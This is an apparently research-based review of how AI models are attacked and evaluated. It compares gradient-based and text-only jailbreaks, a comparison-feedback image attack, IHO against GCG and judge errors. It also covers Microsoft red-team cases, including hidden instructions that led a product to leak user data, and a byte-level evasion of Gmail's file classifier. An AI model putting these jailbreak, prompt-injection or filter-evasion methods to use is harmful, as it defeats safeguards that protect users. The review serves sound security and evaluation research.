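The results don't rank the four kinds of attack, because the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence. Gradient search therefore appears only once, and it might have broken other defences as well. The benchmarks also differ between defences. The experiments do show that, for most of these defences, low attack success rates under fixed prompts were very weak evidence of robustness.

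### Using the target's own comparisons as feedback

An attacker who sees only a model's text output often can't tell whether a failed attempt came close. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, found a way to get this information from the target model itself. Asking for a confidence score did not work. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that accepts images, nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95 when asked how confident it was about a picture's content, and these coarse scores hid gradual progress.

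The model was better at comparing two versions of an input. Zhang and colleagues checked its choices against its logits and found that it preferred the worse version only when the two were close. It more often failed to notice an improvement, which slows an attack but doesn't make it switch to a worse input.

The attack makes a random change, has the target compare the old and new versions, and keeps the new one if the target picks it as closer to the attacker's goal. For images, it takes the random changes from Square Attack but uses the target's comparisons instead of its scores.

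Tests of the attack used 57 ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ limit of 32/255, four times the usual limit. A transfer attack, run for comparison, used three surrogates, all versions of CLIP, an open model that links images with text. The table gives untargeted success rates for seven of the ten models tested. A dash means the API did not return log-probabilities.

| Model | Text only | With log-probabilities | Transfer | Transfer, then text |
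|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | – | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | – | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | – | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Transfer beat the text-only search on all ten models except Claude Haiku 3.5. On GPT-5 mini, transfer fooled the model on 41 images, while the text-only search fooled it on 20. With so few images, each rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The gap on GPT-5 mini is much too large to be chance, but the gap on Claude Opus 4 is only three images and could be.

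Starting from the transferred image and then using the target's comparisons raised success on GPT-5 mini to 80.7%. Zhang and colleagues also report 84.2% when they take the better result of this combined attack and the text-only search. The combined attack helped most where the surrogates matched the target poorly. On Claude Opus 4, it roughly doubled the success rate of transfer alone.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that transfer worked so well on the GPT models because OpenAI's image-processing component resembles CLIP. If so, using a less familiar component would give a developer some protection, though the results for Claude Opus 4 suggest that an attacker could overcome much of that protection with queries.

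The log-probability column gives some idea of what a text-only attacker loses. On GPT-4o mini, the attack's success rate fell from 87.7% with log-probabilities to 50.8% without them. It fell much further on the smallest Qwen model, which always chose the first of the two images and so gave the attacker no useful feedback. On Llama 3.2 90B, the text-only search did better, so the log-probability attack was probably weak for this model.

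Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack because they make better comparisons. The Qwen results support this, with success rising from 5.3% on the 3B model to 21.0% on the 7B and 47.4% on the 72B. The evidence from other models is weaker. Results for the two Llama models differ by a single image, and the attack did worse on Claude Opus 4 than on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. The attack evidently requires a model that can make comparisons, but a more capable model may also recognise altered images better.

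### Why the loss was smaller for text

Log-probabilities made much less difference when Zhang and colleagues attacked text. In 56 prompt-injection tests, the text-only attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 76.8% for the version with log-probabilities. On GPT-4o mini, the text-only attack succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.7% with log-probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues also tried 50 jailbreak requests on each of several models. The text-only and log-probability attacks both reached 100% success on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. On GPT-4.1 mini, the text-only attack reached 98% and the log-probability attack only 56%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the log-probability attack does worse there because it pushes the model directly towards an agreeable opening, which may trigger its training to refuse. Nurlanov and colleagues also found that a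 precise score can be a poor guide to attack success, since the prompt with the lowest loss was not the best one.

The comparisons contributed little to some of these jailbreak results. The attacks started from templates that people had written for particular models, and the template for GPT-4 Turbo alone worked on 54% of requests. The full attack took about six queries on average. If each of six tries had an independent 54% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time, so repeating the template might have worked as well. Repetition explains less of the result on Claude Sonnet 3.5, where the template alone never worked but the full attack reached 100%, or 78% when it started from a random suffix.

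The method also fails if the target declines to compare the prompts. GPT-4o mini always declined in the jailbreak tests, and success on Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 40%. Developers could train models to refuse such comparisons more often, but many honest users also ask models to compare two texts.

### A trained attacker against GCG

An attacker can also train a model to write jailbreaks instead of starting a new search for each request. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, did this with a method called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which needs only the text of the target model's replies. The trained model is a diffusion language model that writes 32-token prompts. In each training cycle, it writes many prompts for each harmful request, the target replies, and a judge model scores how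 harmful the replies are. Training then shifts the model toward prompts like the high-scoring ones and away from prompts like the low-scoring ones.

Limbach and colleagues trained IHO on 60 harmful requests and tested it on those and 40 new ones. They compared it with GCG, which had full access to the target's weights and optimised a suffix for each request. Each method was allowed 512 counted replies per request, and an attack succeeded if the judge, StrongREJECT, scored any reply above 0.8 out of 1. The last three rows show models whose developers had given them extra training against jailbreaks.

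| Target | GCG, 60 requests | IHO, 60 requests | GCG, 40 new requests | IHO, 40 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 88% | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 87% | 82% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 73% | 60% | 80% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 62% | 0% | 72% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 55% | 10% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 57% | 0% | 53% |

An attack that used only text beat a white-box attack on every model. The difference was fairly small on ordinary models and very large on models with extra training.

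The two methods didn't use equal amounts of computation. GCG ran for 500 steps and sampled 50 replies at each step, or 25,000 in all, but only the last 512 counted. IHO's total excludes the replies that Limbach and colleagues collected to train the attacker, although they then used the same attacker for every request. The limit of 512 replies still makes the number of chances to succeed comparable.

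GCG and IHO also differ in their objectives, not only in their access to gradients. GCG optimises for an agreeable opening, while IHO optimises for a reply that the judge rates as harmful. This difference matters especially with Circuit Breakers, which often makes the model produce incoherent text instead of a refusal. A reply that opens with agreement and then turns into gibberish satisfies GCG's loss but is harmless. GCG's score of 0% may therefore reflect its objective more than the value of gradients. Geisler and colleagues had published an attack in 2025 that optimises a judge's score, but Limbach and colleagues did not include it in this comparison.

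Results from Nasr and colleagues support this reading. They reported 100% success against Circuit Breakers with reinforcement learning, using a score that included a harmfulness judge. The requests and success criteria differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a developer who tested this defence only with standard GCG would have reached the wrong conclusion despite complete access to the model, much like the developers in 2018 whose defences masked their gradients.

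### How much the judge changes the result

IHO trains on a judge's scores, so it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Limbach and colleagues therefore had one team member label replies that the judge had scored as harmful, up to 100 for each combination of attack and target. The labeller did not know which attack or target had produced each reply.

They use these labels to estimate how many of the successes are real. If a share p of the replies that the judge flags are truly harmful, and the judge flags K replies to a request, the chance that at least one is harmful is

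1 − (1 − p)^K,

assuming that the judge's errors are independent. With p = 0.3 and five flagged replies, the chance is 83%. With only one flagged reply, it is 30%. The correction therefore reduces the success rate most on well-defended models, where the judge flags few replies.

The judge's largest reported error concerns an earlier attack called Inpainting, which uses the same kind of diffusion model without IHO's training. Inpainting's success rate against Circuit Breakers was 36.7% according to the judge but 11.7% according to the human labels. IHO still did clearly better than Inpainting after the correction. However, the human check did not include GCG, the white-box attack, so it doesn't confirm the exact gap between GCG and IHO. All the human labels also came from one member of the team that developed IHO.

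IHO's advantage over Inpainting was smaller under a second automated judge. On the 40 new requests, StrongREJECT put success against Circuit Breakers at 72% for IHO and 25% for Inpainting. The judge from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, gave 60% and 50%, and it gave both attacks 88% on Llama 3 8B. IHO kept a larger advantage on the two models with adversarial training, so it had not merely overfit to one judge, but StrongREJECT probably overstates the improvement.

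### Smaller tests and wider averages

A smaller comparison seems to show an even greater disadvantage for gradients. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers (2026) ran three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with 18 harmful requests and 500 iterations for each. AttnGCG, a variant of GCG that also increases the model's attention to the suffix, succeeded on one request. PAPILLON, a fuzzer that starts without templates, succeeded on four, and GPTFuzzer, which alters human-written jailbreak templates, succeeded on 15.

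Martignago and colleagues describe these margins as indicative only, because the sample is small. A more serious problem is that an iteration meant different things for different attacks. AttnGCG used its 500 steps to improve one suffix and then had one reply judged, while GPTFuzzer could try 500 templates on each request and needed only one success. The test does suggest that existing human-written templates are a cheap place to start. The whole GPTFuzzer run took about three hours and cost $0.47 in fees for the model that rewrote the templates, while AttnGCG took over six hours and up to 41.6 GB of GPU memory.

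In a broader survey from May 2026, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. They did not test GCG, so the results don't directly measure what gradients add. The table compares LLM-Adaptive, which uses log-probabilities where they are available, with four attacks that need only the model's replies. The token counts come from tests on Llama 3 8B and include tokens used by any attacker model.

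| Attack | Main idea | Average success | Success on o1-mini | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites the request and places it inside another task | 66.6% | 68.5% | 5,682 |
| ActorBreaker | Leads up to the request over several turns | 61.4% | 53.0% | 81,789 |
| LLM-Adaptive | Optimises a suffix with log-probabilities | 57.7% | 0.0% | 444,005 |
| CodeAttacker | Presents the request as computer code | 54.6% | 33.0% | 889 |
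| Best-of-N | Makes random changes to the spelling and layout | 18.1% | 3.5% | 28,781 |

LLM-Adaptive's average combines success rates of at least 91% on six models with rates of at most 5% on the other four (Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). ReNeLLM succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using the target's scores thus gave no clear overall advantage, and the attacks that changed the meaning or setting of a request worked on a wider range of models.

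Average success rates depend heavily on the test conditions. Xu and colleagues report 11% for Best-of-N on Llama 3 8B, while Limbach and colleagues report 73% for the same attack on the same model. Limbach and colleagues allowed 512 tries and used different requests and a different judge, so subtracting one paper's average from another's can't measure how much gradients strengthen an attack.

### The case for access to the weights

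Even if prompt attacks lose so little without gradients, outside testers can still benefit from having a model's weights. With the weights, they can also examine the model's internal calculations, retrain it, or change its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to a model's weights. An auditor with only an API sees the failures that a limited set of inputs triggers and learns little about their causes. Access to the weights lets the auditor run stronger attacks, investigate why a failure occurs and fine-tune the model to check for hidden capabilities. They also want auditors to have information about the training data, the development process and the developer's own tests.

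The evidence above weakens the part of this argument about gradients, which have not made prompt attacks on language models reliably stronger, as they did attacks on image classifiers. The part about retraining models and changing their activations has better support. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared five attacks through the input with six that alter a model's weights or activations, using models from which researchers had tried to remove harmful capabilities.

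Fine-tuning could undo leading removal methods within 16 training steps. The success of the tampering attacks also helped predict how well other prompt attacks would work, usually giving a higher, more cautious estimate. This makes sense because a prompt can affect a model only by changing its activations, while someone who sets them directly can reach states that no known prompt produces. If these attacks fail, the tester has better evidence that a future prompt attack will fail too.

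The main objection is that such tests exaggerate the danger from a closed model. An ordinary API user can't change the model's activations, and there may be no prompt with the same effect. Fine-tuning could also add a capability instead of revealing one the model already had, although 16 steps can add little. Tampering is a realistic attack on a model with public weights. It matters for a closed model if someone steals the weights or the developer offers fine-tuning. Otherwise, the test results are mainly a cautious estimate of the danger.

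Developers also have good reason to worry about security, because every additional copy of the weights could be stolen and a leaked copy can't be recalled. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need their own copy. A developer could let them run gradient and fine-tuning tools through a restricted API, or invite them to work at a secure site under legal agreements like those that protect confidential information in other kinds of audit. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft but leave the developer in control of the tools and computers, so an auditor would have to check that the model being tested is the one the public uses.

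Another objection is cost. A gradient attack on an 8-billion-parameter model already needs a powerful GPU, and a leading model may need many of them, along with staff who can adapt the tools to the developer's private code. Not every test justifies that expense. Giving approved testers log-probabilities would be cheaper and would not expose the weights. Access to them raised the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' image attack on GPT-4o mini by 37 percentage points.

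Some outside testers have trouble keeping even ordinary API access. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during their first experiments, although they had a research grant for this kind of testing. They tested GLM-5.3-Flash instead, a commercial model behind an undisclosed filter. IHO reached 85.0% there when trained on the service's own replies and 92.5% when trained on Qwen2.5 32B. Both figures were measured with StrongREJECT, using 128 attempts at each request.

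## How much closer prompt-only testing is to real attacks

The main argument for prompt-only testing is that it puts the tester in roughly the same position as most attackers, who can't access a closed model's weights. Security researchers emphasized this argument before chatbots became common, when the targets were image classifiers, spam filters and malware detectors.

### Rules that few attackers would follow

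In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined papers that propose defences against small perturbations and found that well over fifty used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a random input from the data, may change it by at most ε in some norm, and wins if the model then gets it wrong. These rules suggest that attackers need their changes to go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where this was true and found no compelling example. They also sorted attackers by the inputs each can submit.

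| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine | A banned person who walks past cameras and guards in disguise |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware |
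| Anything at all | A thief who unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone pirating a broadcast of a match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the match and will put up with the result. This attacker has no need to keep the change to each pixel within 8/255.

The papers only occasionally mentioned a real-world threat. Perhaps the most common example was a stop sign altered so subtly that people would still read it correctly but a self-driving car would not. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Neither method requires any knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs over, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

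Gilmer and colleagues' criticism is about the limit on how much an attacker may change an input, not about gradients. A white-box attacker can ignore that limit, while HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's output labels, is designed to keep its changes small. Chatbot tests have no such limit, so they mostly avoid the problem. But Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether someone with the attacker's goal would choose this kind of attack at all, and that question applies to chatbots too.

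### The evidence about real attackers

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

A cybersecurity company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise web pages that imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They also examined 100 evasive pages by hand and found that the makers had used decades-old tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

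The 9,000 pages were ones the detector was uncertain about, which limits what they can prove. They could include attacks that stop as soon as they reach the decision boundary, but not attacks that continue until the detector confidently classifies the page as harmless, as the Carlini-Wagner attack can. The sample shows that simple tricks work against a commercial detector, but it would miss the most successful attacks of any kind.

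Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-place team's approach, even though it ranks lower by number of queries. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

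The third case is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers and combines machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system delays its decisions, so a spammer may not know which action led to a block, or that a model was involved. ZOO and HopSkipJump require a clear result from each query to determine the next one. Against a system like Facebook's, they are hardly more realistic than an attack that requires the model's weights.

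Later papers have applied the argument to network intrusion detection systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that outsiders have neither gradients nor a practical way to query such systems, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another, which makes gradient attacks harder still. Both this paper and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cite Apruzzese and colleagues for evidence of what attackers actually do, so they extend the claim without adding new evidence of attackers' behavior.

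### How many systems outsiders can query

Attackers' options depend on what companies let them access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1%, or about 11 people, described a system that gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, the access a white-box evasion attack needs. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required.

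They also asked participants how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the number of queries that published black-box attacks need. The attack figures come from *Back in Black*, the survey by Mahmood and colleagues, and are the lowest reported for each attack. Of the participants, 19.1% did not answer.

| Queries | Participants whose systems allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
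|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few companies set their limit in that range. Access tends to be either nearly closed or completely open. An attack that needs 100,000 queries would fit within the limits of about 17% of participants' systems, and one that needs 1,000 within about 24%, so a hundredfold reduction in queries adds only seven percentage points. Reducing the number to a few dozen could add up to 20 more. For another 7.4% of participants, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer.

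The survey supports API-only testing more than white-box testing, but it provides little evidence about chatbots. Grosse and colleagues did not invite people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and many participants had small datasets with fewer than 1,000 features. The answers are also self-reported and cover only the access that companies knowingly give to outsiders. An employee, a customer with special access or a thief may have more access.

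### Testing the whole product

The most direct evidence about language models comes from Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations up to October 2024. One of its eight lessons is that "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system."

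In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused harmful requests in the text prompt but often complied when the team wrote similar instructions on an image. The team didn't need optimisation because the model's safety training had not covered images well enough.

Another operation combined several weaknesses. The team used prompts in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions the product could call. It then hid instructions in content that the product read, which led the model to write a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it extracted private user data. A gradient search on the model alone could have found a prompt that caused bad output, but it would not have shown that the output could leak data.

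The weights are only one part of such a product, and a test of the live endpoint can cover the others.

| Part of the product | What it does | What a test of the weights alone misses |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model the developer's hidden instructions | Leaks of these instructions, and their effect on what the model refuses |
| Filters | Block suspicious prompts and replies | Whether an attack that works on the model also gets past the filters |
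| Retrieval | Adds emails, documents or web pages to the prompt | Instructions that an outsider has hidden in them |
| Tools | Let the model run code, send messages or change records | The damage that a bad reply can do |
| Rate limits | Restrict how often each user can call the service | Whether the attack is too slow to be practical |

An endpoint test covers the parts of a product outside the model only if the tester connects to the finished product. A scanner connected to the underlying model's API has access to neither the weights nor the rest of the product, so its attacks are weaker than those that use the weights and not much more realistic. A team that tests an email assistant this way would miss the most obvious attack on it, an email from a stranger with instructions for the assistant.

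Even a proper endpoint test doesn't show which part of the system stopped an attack. If a filter blocks every harmful prompt, the model behind it may have no resistance of its own, in which case an attacker who gets past the filter will succeed. The developer can check this by testing the model with the filter off, but an outsider cannot.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Their evidence is experience and examples, not a controlled comparison, and their main tool, PyRIT, works mostly through prompts. Their advice to start with simple attacks is easier to defend. If a product fails when someone writes a request on an image, its developer should fix that before running a gradient search.

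### Would anyone notice a gradient attack?

The lack of known gradient attacks may partly reflect how hard they are to recognise. A malicious file or web page doesn't show how it was made. A long string of nonsense at the end of a prompt would look suspicious, but a few changed bytes in a file might not. A company that did notice an attack might not publish what it found.

If criminals had carried out 50 gradient attacks, each with a 2% chance of being recognised and reported, the chance that none would appear in any public record would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. So an empty record is evidence against frequent, easily recognised attacks, but not against a few dozen that are hard to recognise. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, writing "we cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients, and they call for research into how investigators could identify adversarial examples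 after the fact.

Their economic argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the record being complete. Attackers usually choose the easiest method that works, and stretching a logo is easier than training a surrogate. But once developers have blocked the simple tricks, the remaining methods become more attractive, and AI agents like those in *Claudini* may soon take over much of the skilled work in a gradient attack. A developer who expects a product to last several years has to allow for future attackers too.

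### Defenders don't have to test as outsiders

Developers own their models' weights and are free to use them to look for weaknesses before attackers do. A harmful prompt that a developer finds with gradients works just as well for an attacker who finds it by luck. A tester may have two weeks, while thousands of users can try prompts for as long as the product is on sale. Using the weights is one way to make up for the shorter time.

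The strength of this argument depends on how much access to the weights helps an attacker. Gradient attacks on chatbots have not reliably beaten attacks through text, so a developer who can't afford both may find more weaknesses by running a good adaptive search on the finished product.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its gradients. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that these models were about four months behind closed ones. If a company builds its product on an open-weight model, a white-box attack on that model is realistic, although the attacker still has to get past the company's filters and other controls.

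Fine-tuning a public model gives only partial protection, because attackers can still use the public version as a surrogate. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tuned models from third parties. Some of those models were probably public, which would have given attackers a closer substitute than the low figure for white-box access suggests.

It is less clear how much open weights help against closed chatbots. A four-month gap means that the two kinds of model have similar abilities, but the same prompts may not fool both. GCG suffixes often failed to transfer even between two sizes of Llama 2 Chat.

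### Gmail's malware detector

The clearest case for testing with gradients comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), in which Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked the software that checks Gmail attachments for malware.

The most thorough malware scanners are too slow to run on every file, so Gmail checks files in stages. A quick scan looks for signs of known malware. A classifier called Magika then identifies the file's type, such as PDF, spreadsheet or program, and sends it to a scanner for that type. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the file may go to a scanner designed for Windows programs, which is likely to miss the malware.

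Magika is a small neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published its weights and was using the same ones in Gmail at the time, so the researchers had white-box access to one part of a live security system.

An attack on Magika, Google's file-type classifier, adapted GCG to change bytes instead of tokens. It changed only bytes that the file format doesn't rely on, so the files still worked. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files in seven common formats. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

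With Google's permission, the researchers then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their accounts, and Gmail delivered it. They used the gradient to get the file past Magika, but the other steps took ordinary knowledge of the system. Gmail sent any file with a .pdf extension straight to the PDF scanner, so the researchers had to remove the extension, which makes the file less likely to open on the victim's computer. They had also chosen malware that popular antivirus programs did not yet recognise. The test used one file, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

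Gmail used the same weights as the public release, so this live attack did not have to transfer between models. Nasr and colleagues tested transfer separately, to see what would happen if Google kept its production model secret. Attacks developed on one copy of Magika and tried on another, which differed only in the randomness of its training, succeeded 35% of the time when they changed 10 bytes, compared with 90% when the attackers had the right weights. Attacking several copies at once raised the rate considerably. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads lowered the success rate at first, but training many surrogates with different settings brought it back above 90%.

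Ordinary adversarial training against changes of 15 bytes reduced accuracy on normal files from 99% to below 90%, which would be unacceptable in a service that handles billions of emails. The researchers instead scrambled the bytes with a secret key before passing them to the model, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method. They trained 512 surrogates to attack the new model, and report that even a well-resourced attacker would have to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has since put this defence into Gmail. It protects against transfer attacks, but an attacker who could query the live system many times might still succeed.

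The study leaves some doubt about how much the gradient matters. Nasr and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks byte changes at random and keeps the best, and they note that enough random changes can fool even the defended model. They concede, much as Gilmer and colleagues had argued, that malware writers have no particular reason to change only a few bytes, since a file with 1,000 altered bytes can be just as harmful as one with 13. The gradient is useful for finding the few bytes that matter most, but a criminal may not need to change so few.

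### What API testers don't pay for

Testers who use an API see what attackers see, but they often don't face the same constraints. A provider may exempt an approved tester from bans and query limits, and the tester's employer pays for the queries. A real attacker who keeps sending forbidden requests may lose their account.

Suppose each flagged prompt has a 2% chance of getting the account suspended. An account then lasts for 50 flagged prompts on average, so an attack that sends 800 prompts, 600 of them flagged, would use up about 12 accounts. Replacing them is a minor nuisance if anyone can open an account with an email address, but a serious obstacle if each account requires a payment card and proof of identity. A tester with an account exempt from suspension would report the same success rate in both cases.

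The number of flags an attack raises can therefore matter as much as its success rate. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a 2026 UK AI Security Institute study by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, found that an automated decision-based attack defeated safeguards on leading companies' models but raised many flags. Few scanner reports would show this, because they count how many attacks worked, not how many times the provider could have noticed.

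Bans and monitoring are less useful once someone has found a working prompt. The person searching for it may lose a dozen accounts, but anyone who copies it needs only one query. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than GCG suffixes. The protection from monitoring then depends on how quickly the provider finds and blocks the shared prompt and close variations of it.

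Testers can also be weaker than real attackers. Researchers who follow the rules have to stop when a provider suspends them, as OpenAI did with Limbach and colleagues, but a criminal can carry on with stolen accounts. Most testers have a deadline and work alone or in small teams, while attackers can wait until a new feature introduces a weakness.

Scanners and criminals also have different goals. A scanner records a success when the judge flags a reply, but a criminal wants money, data or access to a system, and a harmful reply may not help with that. A phishing page, for example, has to deceive its victim as well as the detector. Criminals also don't have to use the product under test. Someone who wants help writing scam emails can run an open-weight model without filters or bans, which may be easier than getting around the product's safeguards.
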